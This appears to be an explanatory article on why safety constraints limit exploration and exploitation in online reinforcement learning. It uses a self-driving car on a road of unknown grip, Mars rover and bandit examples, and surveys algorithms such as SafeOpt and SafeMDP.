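# Why safety constraints limit both exploration and exploitation in online reinforcement learning

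## Online reinforcement learning, safety constraints and the example of the car

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from the rewards and observations that its actions produce. In online reinforcement learning, the agent keeps learning while it is in use, whereas many other agents learn in a simulator and stop learning before they are put to use. For example, an online heating controller can learn how fast a room loses heat while it is heating that room.

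An online reinforcement learning agent exploits when it chooses the action that looks best on present information, and explores when it chooses an action for the information it will bring. Much of the field's theory is about how to divide the agent's time between the two. A safety constraint restricts the states or actions allowed at every step, including while the agent is still learning. Benjamin Schiffer and Lucas Janson, of Harvard's statistics department, argue that such a constraint hinders both exploration and exploitation.

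### Learning by acting

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard model, the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent observes the current state and takes an action. It then moves to a new state, drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the old state and the action, and receives a numerical reward. The agent aims to collect as much total reward as possible. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Control engineers call it a controller, and they often minimize costs instead of maximizing rewards. In the online problem, the agent does not know in advance how its actions change the state, and sometimes it does not know the rewards either.

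Suppose a delivery van must take one of two routes every morning. Route A has averaged 30 minutes over many trips. The van has taken route B once, on a bad day, and needed 34 minutes. Exploitation means taking A. But if B really averages 25 minutes, a van that always exploits will lose five minutes a day for as long as it runs, because it will never collect the data that would show this. Five mornings on B would probably be enough to tell which route is faster. If B did average 34 minutes, those five trips would take 20 minutes longer in total than five trips on A.

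Regret is the usual measure of how well an agent handles this. It is the total reward lost, or extra cost paid, compared with a policy that knew the environment from the start:

regret over T steps = (total reward of the best policy) − (total reward of the agent)

The van that never leaves route A has a regret of 500 minutes after 100 days. Under safety constraints, regret is measured against the best *safe* policy chosen with full knowledge of the environment, so it excludes reward that the agent could have earned only by breaking the limits. With a good learning algorithm, regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

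The simplest way to explore is at random. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the agent takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random one with some small probability, say one in ten. The van would then take the less favoured route on about one morning in twenty. That is enough to correct its mistake about B, but unless the probability shrinks over time, the van will still sometimes take A long after it has learned that B is better.

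Optimism is more efficient. The agent judges each action by the best value that the data still allow. After many trips on A and one on B, the van can place A's average between 29 and 31 minutes, but B's only between 20 and 48. It takes B because 20 is better than 29. If B really averages 25 minutes, the range narrows around 25 and the van stays with B. If B averages 34, the lower end of its range will rise above 29 after a number of trips, and the van will go back to A. The agent therefore tries the actions it knows least about, and keeps choosing them only if the results are good.

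Both methods work well here because the worst outcome of a trial is a slow morning.

### The argument and where it comes from

Schiffer and Janson (2025) argue in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* that safety constraints limit both exploration and exploitation. Constraints reduce an algorithm's ability to explore because it "must take actions that are known to be safe". The agent cannot try an action until it has grounds to think the action is safe, however much it would learn from trying it. Less obviously, constraints also reduce the ability to exploit, because acting on what the agent has learned "may lead to unsafe states". The agent judges which action is best using an estimate of the environment, and errors in that estimate can cause it to violate the safety constraint.

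Schiffer and Janson (2026) give the example of a self-driving car that learns to navigate a new environment in real time. It has to adjust its speed and acceleration to conditions it does not know beforehand, such as wind speed and friction, without hitting anything. The car is only an illustration, because the paper's theorems concern a much simpler system with one position and one control. Whether real cars learn on the road is a separate question. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the Learning for Dynamics and Control conference in June 2026.

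An earlier companion paper, Schiffer and Janson (2024), uses the example of a drone instead of a car. The drone cannot explore by accelerating into a building. Schiffer and Janson write that the usual balance between exploration and exploitation becomes a balance among exploration, exploitation and safety, and that the agent must both learn safely and learn how to be safe later. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, describes much the same difficulty. A policy can learn only through actions that are safe under every plausible model of the environment, and starting from those actions it must reach the behaviour that suits the true model.

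AI safety researchers named safe exploration as a problem in the 2010s. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) pointed out that random and optimistic exploration do nothing to avoid dangerous situations. A year later, Leike and colleagues built a small test environment for the problem, in which a robot that is not waterproof must cross an island without touching the water, even on its first attempts.

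### A car on a road of unknown grip

Schiffer and Janson give no numbers for their car, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose a car drives along a straight, level road and can detect obstacles up to 60 m ahead. There may be an obstacle just beyond that distance, so the safety constraint is that the car must always be able to stop within 60 m. The reward is distance covered, so driving faster earns more. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) uses the same conflict as motivation, with a car that earns reward for getting from one point to another as fast as possible while traffic safety standards restrict how it may drive.

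How fast can it go? The answer depends on the grip between tyres and road, which engineers express as a coefficient of friction, μ. A car of mass m at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². With the brakes fully on, friction pushes back with a force μmg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The car stops once friction has used up the energy, after a distance d with μmg·d = ½mv². The mass cancels:

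d = v² / (2μg), and so the highest safe speed is v = √(2μg·60)

This is the textbook formula. AASHTO (1994), the design manual of the association of American state highway officials, gives it as d = V²/(254f), where V is the speed in km/h and f is the coefficient of friction. The constant 254 combines 2 × 9.81 with the conversion from km/h.

The true value of μ on this road is 0.7, which makes the highest safe speed 28.7 m/s, or 103 km/h. The car starts with only the information that μ is between 0.3 and 0.9.

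Those values are realistic. According to Queensland Government's *Stopping distances on wet and dry roads*, an average family car needs 56 m of braking from 100 km/h on a dry road, which implies a μ of 0.70. Nave, in *Stopping Distance for Auto*, takes 0.8 as a nominal figure for good tyres on a good surface. For the whole range of surfaces there are the average decelerations that the Finnish road safety body uses in Liikenneturva's *Stopping distance*. Dividing them by g gives μ, and the formula then gives the highest speed from which a car can stop within 60 m:

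| Surface | Deceleration (m/s²) | μ | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 9 | 0.92 | 32.9 m/s (118 km/h) |
| Wet | 6 | 0.61 | 26.8 m/s (97 km/h) |
| Snow | 3 | 0.31 | 19.0 m/s (68 km/h) |
| Ice | 1.5 | 0.15 | 13.4 m/s (48 km/h) |

A range of 0.3 to 0.9 means that the road could still be packed snow or dry asphalt, but not ice. A real car would have a thermometer and a camera and would start with a narrower range, but the wide range makes the effects easier to see.

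The example omits several factors, the largest of which is reaction time. The Queensland table adds 42 m of travel at 100 km/h before the driver brakes, which corresponds to a delay of 1.5 seconds. With that delay, the highest safe speed at μ = 0.7 would be about 20 m/s instead of 28.7. An automatic system can react faster, but at 28.7 m/s the car still travels almost 3 m in each tenth of a second. The example also treats μ as fixed, although AASHTO warns that measured friction falls as the initial speed rises and varies with tyre pressure, tread and the state of the surface. It assumes a level road as well. The Danish formula in Trafitec's *Braking distance friction and driver behaviour* (2024) adds the slope to μ, so a 5% descent would lower the limit by about 1 m/s. The logic of the argument still holds, because these effects only change the speed at which the car becomes unsafe.

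### What sort of limit the argument needs

Researchers formulate safety constraints in several ways that are not interchangeable. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ones, three of which matter here.

The most popular is a limit on total expected cost. Every step carries a safety cost c, and the average total over a run must not exceed a threshold ξ:

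E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H] ≤ ξ

Under such a limit, a car may drive too fast on some days if it drives slowly enough on others to compensate. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how loose this can be with a small example. At each step the agent can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the damage for good. If the *expected* damage is limited to five units, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. The damage then averages five units, but one run in six does none and about one in seven does more than ten units. If the damage in every run is limited to five units, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right.

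A limit at every step is stricter, because c must stay below the threshold each time the agent acts, and a low c at one step can't make up for a high c later. Amani and colleagues use this kind of limit. More recently, Roknilamouki et al. (2025) used it in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs Under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* and tested their algorithm on a simulated driving task. The car's rule about stopping within 60 m is also a limit of this kind.

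Then there is a limit on the probability that anything at all goes wrong during the run:

P(at least one unsafe state during the run) ≤ δ

The safety constraint applies to the whole run, so small risks at each step accumulate. An agent that fails with probability one in a thousand at each step, independently, has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand steps. To keep the risk for the whole run at 1%, it can divide that risk equally among the steps, which allows one in 100,000 per step.

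A limit on expected cost can also limit the probability of any unsafe step. If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most 0.01, the probability of having any is also at most 0.01. The converse fails, because a car with a 1% chance of a run with fifty unsafe steps, and otherwise none, has an expected count of 0.5. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), who train humanoid and flying robots, likewise note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an expected-cost limit can imply the probabilistic one if the cost is chosen correctly, but that the two are not equivalent.

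When a safety constraint must hold matters as much as its form. Mestres and colleagues observe that the well-known methods for expected-cost limits aim for a final policy that respects the limit, but generally do not guarantee that the agent respects it throughout learning. One exception is the algorithm in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which keeps to an expected-total limit in every episode.

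Schiffer and Janson require that, with high probability, the safety constraint hold at every step of the run, including the first. An agent that had to be safe with probability one could hardly use its own data, because anything it infers from noisy measurements has some chance of being wrong. Schiffer and Janson instead require the probability of any violation to shrink faster than 1/T as the number of steps T grows, in every environment that the agent's starting information allows.

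### Why a penalty is not a constraint

It may be simpler to penalize danger in the reward than to impose a separate safety constraint. *FAITH* (2026), a paper on safety filters for reinforcement learning, gives the usual method, which replaces the reward r with r − β·max(h, 0), where h measures how far the state is over the limit and β is a weight. The agent then trades safety against performance within one objective, and β determines which takes priority.

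In the example, the car earns one point for each m/s of speed and loses β points for each metre by which its stopping distance exceeds 60 m. With β = 0.2 and the true grip of 0.7, the best speed is 34.3 m/s, from which the car needs 86 m to stop. Raising β to 0.24 or more lowers the best speed to 28.7 m/s, exactly the limit. If the penalty grows with the square of the excess, no finite weight is enough, because the penalty for a very small excess is less than the reward for the extra speed. According to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties typically match the constrained problem exactly only as the weight goes to infinity. But very large weights make the learning signal noisier and can leave the agent overcautious.

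The necessary weight β also depends on the environment. It would be about 0.16 at μ = 0.3 and about 0.27 at μ = 0.9, so the designer has to choose β without knowing μ. The designer can choose a large value to be safe, but whatever the value of β, an agent that learns from penalties finds out where they begin by incurring them. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most existing methods impose the penalty only after a violation. This is acceptable in a video game, but a car would learn its stopping distance by failing to stop in time.

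### Which actions the agent knows to be safe

Whether a speed is safe depends on μ, which is unknown, so we have to define "known to be safe", which we do in two steps.

The confidence set contains the values of the unknown quantities that the data have not ruled out, at a stated probability. For the car, it starts as the interval from 0.3 to 0.9. Schiffer and Janson fit an estimate to the data so far and include every value within a distance ε of it, where ε is large enough that the set contains the true values with high probability. As more data come in, ε can shrink.

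The known-safe set consists of the actions, or states, that are safe for *every* value in the confidence set. For the car it is

all speeds v with v²/(2μg) ≤ 60 for every μ between 0.3 and 0.9

The stopping distance is longest where the grip is poorest, so only the lower end of the interval matters, and the known-safe speeds are those up to √(2 × 0.3 × 9.81 × 60) = 18.8 m/s, or 68 km/h. Amani and colleagues do the same for more general problems. For each action, their algorithm estimates the quantity that the safety constraint limits, adds an allowance for the uncertainty in the estimate, and allows the action only if the sum stays below the limit. They call the set of allowed actions an inner approximation of the true safe set. Every action in it is safe as long as the confidence set contains the true value, but it leaves out some safe actions. For the car, it leaves out all the safe speeds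 between 18.8 and 28.7 m/s.

New data can reduce uncertainty about the road without enlarging the known-safe set. For example, the known-safe speed stays the same if the data lower the upper end of the interval from 0.9 to 0.8. It rises to 24.3 m/s if they instead raise the lower end from 0.3 to 0.5.

The set is also only as reliable as the information used to define it. If the road were in fact icy, with a μ of 0.15, a car that kept to the 18.8 m/s limit would need about 118 m to stop, nearly twice the distance visible ahead.

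On the actual road, where μ is 0.7, the car is safe at 18.8 m/s but travels 9.9 m less each second than a car given the true μ. Its regret grows by about 36 km for each hour of driving until the car gathers data at 18.8 m/s or less that raise the lower end of its interval for μ.

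## How the constraint limits exploration

Like the car, any agent that must satisfy its constraint at every step may take only actions in its known-safe set, and it learns only from the actions it takes.

### One round, step by step

Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, study an agent that repeatedly picks an action and then observes a noisy reward and a noisy cost. The expected cost must not exceed a limit τ in any round. Each round goes as follows:

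1. The agent estimates the unknown quantities from all its data so far.
2. It forms the confidence set C around that estimate.
3. For each action, it computes the worst-case cost, which is the highest cost that any value in C would imply.
4. It keeps the actions whose worst-case cost is at most τ. These form the known-safe set.
5. It takes one of them and adds the observed reward and cost to its data.

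If θ stands for the unknown quantities, the result of step 4 is

known-safe set = { actions x : cost(x, θ) ≤ τ for every θ in C }

For the car, θ is the grip μ, the cost is the stopping distance and τ is 60 m, so at first the set contains speeds up to 18.8 m/s.

Pacchiano and colleagues assume that the expected cost is a linear function of the action. Like Amani and colleagues, they calculate the worst-case cost by adding an allowance for uncertainty to the estimated cost. The allowance is small for actions similar to those the agent has often taken, so the agent can add an untried action to the known-safe set using data about a similar one.

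### Why random and optimistic exploration break the constraint

Suppose the car can reach 40 m/s and follows the epsilon-greedy rule, choosing a random speed on one step in ten. Every speed above 28.7 m/s is unsafe, so 28% of the random choices break the constraint. Over 100 steps, the car has a 94% chance of breaking it at least once.

An optimistic car would violate the safety constraint on the first step. It would assume the highest grip consistent with the data, 0.9, and drive at 32.5 m/s. At that speed, it would need 77 m to stop on the actual road.

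*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) gives a milder example with film ratings. An algorithm recommended films one at a time, and a film counted as unsafe if the user had rated it below the average of all ratings. For one user, who had given *Return of the Jedi* a 5, an optimistic algorithm recommended *Star Wars*, *Men in Black*, *A Close Shave* and *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, the last of which was below the average. SafeOpt, the paper's proposed algorithm, recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, which were all above it.

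Both strategies become safe if the agent applies them only within the known-safe set, but then it may stop learning. Under this restriction, a car using the optimistic strategy drives at 18.8 m/s, the most rewarding speed it is allowed, and stays there because cruising provides no information about μ. In simulations by Sui and colleagues, a similarly restricted optimistic algorithm sometimes got stuck because it neglected low-reward actions at the edge of the safe set, even though trying them would have enlarged the set.

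### Testing the brakes

The car can measure grip only by using it. If it brakes at a deceleration a without slipping, μ is at least a/g. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² shows that μ is at least 0.2, which was already known. Hours of such driving would leave the known-safe speed at 18.8 m/s.

On a straight, empty road, the car can instead brake at 0.5 g, or 4.9 m/s². If the tyres hold, μ is at least 0.5 and the permitted speed rises to 24.3 m/s. The car then travels about 4.5 m less each second than it could if μ were known, instead of 9.9 m less. If the tyres slip, μ is less than 0.5, but the car can still stop within 60 m because it was travelling at 18.8 m/s and μ is at least 0.3.

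| Hardest braking without slipping | Lower end of the interval for μ | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 g or less | 0.3 | 18.8 m/s (68 km/h) |
| 0.4 g | 0.4 | 21.7 m/s (78 km/h) |
| 0.5 g | 0.5 | 24.3 m/s (87 km/h) |
| 0.6 g | 0.6 | 26.6 m/s (96 km/h) |
| 0.7 g | 0.7 | 28.7 m/s (103 km/h) |

A full emergency stop would be even more informative, because the tyres would reach their limit at 0.7 g and the measured deceleration would give μ directly, to within measurement error.

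The same test is dangerous in other states. Suppose another vehicle is following 20 m behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The vehicle needs 28 m more than the car to stop, so it hits the car. Or suppose the road bends with a radius of 150 m. Cornering at 18.8 m/s already requires a friction coefficient of 0.24. Cornering and braking forces act at right angles, so braking at 0.5 g raises the required coefficient to √(0.24² + 0.5²), or about 0.55. If μ were 0.5, the car could slide off the road, whereas on a straight road it would only take longer to stop.

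The known-safe set therefore has to consist of state-action pairs. The car may have to wait for a straight stretch with nobody behind it before it can learn anything, and even then the test has to be worth the time it takes.

### Why safe actions must carry information about untried ones

Braking at 18.8 m/s gives the car information about braking at 24 m/s because the same μ governs both. Without such a link, safe exploration is impossible. Pacchiano and colleagues point this out for the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which each action has its own unknown reward and cost, unrelated to those of the others. The agent can estimate an action's cost only by taking that action, which may violate the limit, and repeating the safe action provides no information about the others.

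Comparing two environments shows how much reward an agent can lose because of the safety constraint. Action A is known to be safe and earns 0.6 per round. Action B earns 1, and is safe in the first environment but unsafe in the second. The data from A look the same in both, so the agent has to behave the same way in both until it tries B. If the probability of ever trying B must be at most 1% in the second environment, it is also at most 1% in the first. In at least 99% of runs in the first environment, the agent therefore never tries B and loses 0.4 per round. Its expected regret there is at least 396 after 1,000 rounds, and this lower bound keeps growing at the same rate for any algorithm that meets the constraint.

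This impossibility depends on the form of the constraint. If the constraint limits only the expected cost, the agent can choose at random between A and B. Suppose A costs 0.2, the limit is 0.5 and no action can cost more than 1. The agent can then take B with a probability of up to 0.375, and soon learn its cost, because even if B costs 1, the expected cost is 0.625 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 1 = 0.5. Randomizing like this would be of little use in a self-driving car, because a crash does the same harm however unlikely it was.

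For the stricter constraint, Pacchiano and colleagues require the set of actions to be star-convex around the safe action. This means that if an action is available, so is everything on the straight line between it and the safe action. The agent can then approach a promising action gradually. It may go the fraction

γ = (τ − c₀) / (worst-case cost of the promising action − c₀)

of the way, where c₀ is the cost of the safe action. With τ = 0.5, c₀ = 0.2 and a worst-case cost of 0.8, it may go half the way. If data gathered there lower the worst-case cost to 0.6, it may go three quarters of the way, and at 0.5 it may take the action itself.

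### Mixing a safe action with an exploratory one

Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, turn this idea into a simple recipe. In their problem the expected reward, which is again linear in the action, must not fall below a threshold b in any round. The agent knows a baseline action that earns at least b₀, which is more than b. It explores with

(1 − ρ) × safe action + ρ × random action

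The difference b₀ − b is the agent's exploration budget for each round, and it determines how large ρ may be. Suppose the possible actions fill a disk of radius r, and moving one unit across the disk changes the expected reward by at most S. The random action is at most 2r away from the safe one, so the mixture is at most 2rρ away and earns at most 2rρS less. It is safe as long as

ρ ≤ (b₀ − b) / (2rS)

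In Khezeli and Bitar's simulation, r and S were both 1, the baseline earned 2.24, and the best action would have earned 2.4. They set the threshold at 80% of the baseline, or 1.79, which gives ρ = 0.224. Each exploratory action was therefore a weighted mix of about 78% safe action and 22% random action. The expected reward stayed above the threshold at every step of all 250 runs.

The known-safe set expanded gradually over 50,000 rounds. As it grew, the algorithm replaced the baseline with whichever action had the highest guaranteed reward, and explored around that action. Khezeli and Bitar also ran an algorithm whose constraint applied only to the total reward so far. This second algorithm had less regret at first, but broke the per-round limit early.

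The method works only for actions that the agent can blend. Khezeli and Bitar have in mind medical treatments, which a doctor can combine in different proportions. The method doesn't work for a choice such as whether a car should change lanes, because the car can't mix the two options.

### Growing the safe set from a seed

SafeOpt needs no blending. It relies on smoothness, which means that similar actions have similar results. A function f is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if

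|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

so L is a limit on how steeply f can rise or fall. Suppose f(x) has to stay at or above a threshold h, and the data show that f(x) is at least ℓ(x). Then a different action x′ is also safe if

ℓ(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h

The algorithm starts with a seed, a small set of actions known to be safe. It tries some of them, uses the rule to add their neighbours, tries some of those, and so on.

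For example, a car's designers may not know the formula for stopping distance, only that each extra m/s of speed adds at most 5 m on this road. At 18.8 m/s, the car measures a stopping distance of 25.7 m, which is 34.3 m below the 60 m limit. It may therefore go 34.3/5 = 6.9 m/s faster, or 25.6 m/s. At that speed it measures 47.9 m, which permits 28.1 m/s, and the next measurement permits 28.6 m/s. The steps get smaller as the car approaches the true maximum safe speed of 28.7 m/s.

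If each measurement could be wrong by 2 m, the car would have to add 2 m to each one and would never exceed 28.2 m/s. Sui and colleagues therefore define the reachable set as everything the agent can add by applying the rule repeatedly when it knows f only to within an error ε. No algorithm with the same information can establish that anything outside this set is safe.

SafeOpt estimates f with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best estimate and an error band for every action, including untried ones. It tries the action with the widest error band among those that could enlarge the safe set or turn out to be the best. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt tries only safe actions and eventually finds one within ε of the best in the reachable set.

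### A rover on Mars

SafeOpt can switch from any safe action to any other, but a robot has to travel from one place to the next. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extends the method to this case with an algorithm called SafeMDP. The algorithm visits a new state only if the state meets the safety threshold, can be reached from the current safe set, and has a safe route back, which keeps the agent out of dead ends.

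They tested it in a simulation with real terrain data from Mars. The map covered 120 by 70 m in one-metre cells, and a rover could move one cell up, down, left or right. Climbing a slope of more than 30° could damage the rover, so they cautiously set the threshold at 25°. The rover started on flat ground, near a hill too steep to climb and a crater that it could enter but not leave. It had to estimate the heights from noisy measurements.

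In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the area that the rover could safely reach, without attempting an unsafe move. The alternatives did much worse:

- Random exploration attempted an unsafe move after a while.
- Without the safety threshold, the rover crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move.
- Without the return condition, it soon reached a state with no safe path onward.
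- A version that always measured the most uncertain safe move, whether or not this could enlarge the safe set, was safe but covered only a small part of the area.

The last comparison shows that an agent has to aim its exploration at the edge of the safe set for the set to grow quickly. The result is weaker evidence for the safety guarantee, because Turchetta and colleagues fixed the width of the error band at a constant instead of using their theorem's formula, which would have made the rover more cautious.

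Gaussian processes are also slow. Their computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so twice as many measurements take about eight times as long. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Its algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, stores a few running sums for each cell of the map. A new measurement changes only the sums for the cells around it, so the time per update doesn't grow as the agent collects data.

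Murali and colleagues compared CoLSafe-MDP with an earlier algorithm based on Gaussian processes, which Wachi and Sui (2020) introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. On a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain, CoLSafe-MDP completed the exploration phase in 0.79 seconds with no unsafe steps, while the older algorithm took 10.73 seconds and made one unsafe step. They report that CoLSafe-MDP certified 1,979 states as safe and the older algorithm certified 674. The figure of 1,979 can't be right for that grid, which has only 1,600 cells, a sixth of them unsafe. The older algorithm also used a rule that stops expansion early, so its safe set would have been smaller anyway.

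The new method takes less computing time but needs more measurements. Its error band includes a term, equal to L times the averaging radius, that more data cannot shrink. The method suits a rover with a weak processor and plenty of time, but it is a poor choice when each measurement requires a hard stop on a public road.

### Safe regions that the agent cannot reach

An agent that expands its safe set outward from a few known safe actions can't reach a safe region that lies beyond an unsafe one. For example, suppose a machine runs safely below 3,000 revolutions per minute and above 5,000 but vibrates dangerously in between, and its most productive speed is 6,000. An agent that starts at 2,000 can extend its safe set towards 3,000 but no further, even if its measurements are perfect.

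Under the smoothness rule, the agent can certify 6,000 from a speed below 3,000 only if the safety margin at the lower speed is at least L times the distance between them. A margin that large would mean every speed in between is safe too, since they are all closer. Some of them are unsafe, so the margin must be smaller and the agent can't certify 6,000. With several settings to adjust, the agent can sometimes go around an unsafe region, but not if the region completely separates the two safe ones.

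Better algorithms of the same type would not help, because the agent lacks information. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) avoids the problem by requiring a larger and more informative seed, so the agent starts with enough information to judge actions far from it. For a linear constraint, the number of seed actions has to grow in proportion to the number of dimensions.

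*GoSafe* (2021) uses a fallback policy instead. A robot takes some time to get into trouble, so it can start trying a distant policy and switch to the fallback while it can still recover. The method found separate safe regions in experiments on a Furuta pendulum, a pendulum on a rotating arm. The fallback works only if danger builds up gradually and the agent knows which states it can recover from. For example, switching to a safer dosing policy doesn't undo a harmful dose that a patient has already taken.

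### Where the smoothness constant comes from

The most serious criticism of these methods is that their guarantees depend on constants that nobody knows. In the car example, the designers knew that each extra m/s adds at most 5 m to the stopping distance, which is correct up to about 34 m/s if μ is 0.7. But if μ were 0.35, the car would measure a stopping distance of 51.4 m at 18.8 m/s, and the rule would then permit 20.5 m/s, at which the car needs 61 m to stop. The right constant depends on the grip, which the car was supposed to learn.

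A constant that is too large is safe but can stop exploration. Suppose the designers assume 20 m instead of 5, and the car can change its speed only in steps of 1 m/s. The car then needs at least 20 m to spare for each step, and on the actual road it gets stuck at 23.8 m/s.

SafeOpt needs a second constant as well, a bound on the norm of f. The norm is a single number that measures how large and how irregular the function is, and it determines how wide the error band has to be. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, observe that, as far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used a rule of thumb for the width instead. They tested what this does to safety by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on a function they had generated themselves, each time from a random safe starting point:

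| Width of the error band | Runs with an unsafe action, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at two standard deviations | 2,862 |
| From the theory, with the correct norm | 0 |
| From the theory, with a norm that was too low | 1,338 |

The theoretical width was meant to keep the failure rate below 1%, or 100 runs, but with the wrong norm the rate was 13%. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), engineers cannot yet derive a bound on the correct norm from the knowledge they typically have.

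Fiedler and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm whose safety depends only on L and on a limit E to the measurement error. If the agent tries x and measures y, it treats x′ as safe when

y − E − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h

The Gaussian process still guides the choice among safe actions, but an error in it can no longer cause an unsafe action. Engineers can also interpret L, because it is a maximum rate of change. They still have to obtain its value, however, and Fiedler and colleagues note that the agent can't estimate L by experiment, since the experiments would already have to be safe.

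Other researchers keep the Gaussian process and drop L. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) does this for a small flying robot, and *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines the reachable set through the Gaussian process alone. Safety then depends entirely on the error band, which is the part that failed in the experiments with SafeOpt. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) addresses that weakness with a method that deliberately overestimates the norm from data and comes with a proof of safety. It also notes that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm.

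Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because an agent that knows nothing about how actions relate to one another faces the same problem as in a multi-armed bandit with unrelated actions. In practice, engineers also need a way to check the assumption. In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) applied the approach based on L and E to the steering controller of a self-driving test car. The algorithm chose new controller settings after each lap of a test track, and improved the controller without letting the car leave the track or break any other safety constraint. Menn and colleagues suggest obtaining L from simulations or from an analysis of how sensitive the car is to its settings. If L comes from a simulation, the safety guarantee depends on the simulation's accuracy, which engineers can test before the car drives its first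 lap.

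## How the constraint limits exploitation

Suppose the car has finished its brake tests and estimated μ. To exploit that estimate, it would drive at the highest speed from which it could stop within 60 m if the estimate were exactly right. Acting as if an estimate were exact is called certainty equivalence.

### What a small error does at the limit

The true μ is 0.7. If the estimate is 0.8, the car drives at 30.7 m/s, which is 2 m/s too fast. If an obstacle then appears 60 m ahead, the car needs 68.6 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 10.8 m/s (39 km/h).

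An estimate of 0.6 is wrong by the same amount, but it makes the car drive at 26.6 m/s. The car covers 2.1 m less each second and stops in time.

The car chooses an unsafe speed only when its estimate is above 0.7. If the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the car breaks the safety constraint half the time. Better data can make the error smaller without changing this probability. With an estimate of 0.71, the car drives at 28.9 m/s, needs 60.9 m to stop and hits the obstacle at 3.4 m/s. The error is a tenth as large as before, and the impact speed is about a third as large.

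The chance of exceeding at least one limit grows with the number of limits. A factory controller might set temperature and pressure each to its estimated limit. If each estimate is too high half the time and the two errors are independent, at least one setting will exceed its true limit three quarters of the time.

The same error matters much less in a problem without a limit. Suppose the road has no obstacles, but using fuel reduces the car's reward. The car earns one point per metre and loses points at a rate that grows with the square of its speed, so its net reward per second is v − v²/57.4, where v is its speed in m/s. The best speed is again 28.7 m/s, which earns 14.35 points per second. If a wrong estimate of fuel consumption makes the car choose 30.7 m/s, it earns 14.28 points per second, or half a percent less. It would lose just as much at 26.7 m/s, and neither error is dangerous.

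Certainty equivalence is therefore reasonable for saving fuel but bad for choosing a stopping distance. Schiffer and Janson likewise point out that, in their setting, the best controller for the estimated system is "not guaranteed to be safe" for the real one.

### Why the best safe action tends to lie on the limit

The half-the-time argument applies only if the constraint is binding, meaning that the best safe action is exactly at the limit. The car's constraint is binding because the reward keeps rising with speed. For a room heater whose reward peaks at 21 °C, a requirement to stay below 30 °C is not binding.

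Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study limits on expected total cost. They prove that if every policy that would be best without the limit exceeds it, then every best policy under the limit has an expected cost equal to the limit. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the limit is 5 and the supposedly best safe policy has an expected reward of 10 and an expected cost of 3, while the best policy without a limit has a reward of 20 and a cost of 9. An agent could follow the second policy in a randomly chosen third of its runs and the first policy in the rest. Its average cost would be 5 and its average reward 13.3, so the first policy was not the best safe one.

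Such averaging does not help when the constraint must hold at every step. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) uses a different argument for problems in which the reward and the constrained quantity are both linear in the action. If the best action earns a positive reward, the agent cannot be able to enlarge it by 10% and remain safe, because the larger action would earn 10% more. The best action must therefore reach either the safety limit or the limit of what the agent can do in that direction.

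*Safety by Design* (2026) describes a one-dimensional case. The action is a single quantity, and the expected reward is an unknown factor times an increasing function of that quantity. If the factor is positive, the best action is the largest feasible one, but if it is negative, the best action is zero and the agent has no reason to go near the upper limit.

### The cost of keeping a distance

An agent can avoid breaking the constraint half the time by aiming below its estimate of the limit. The distance it keeps is the back-off. Suppose the error in the car's estimate of μ follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. The car subtracts a back-off from the estimate before calculating its speed:

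| Back-off in μ | Chance of exceeding the limit | Speed if the estimate is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 28.7 m/s |
| 0.02 | 16% | 28.3 m/s |
| 0.04 | 2.3% | 27.9 m/s |
| 0.085 | 0.001% | 26.9 m/s |

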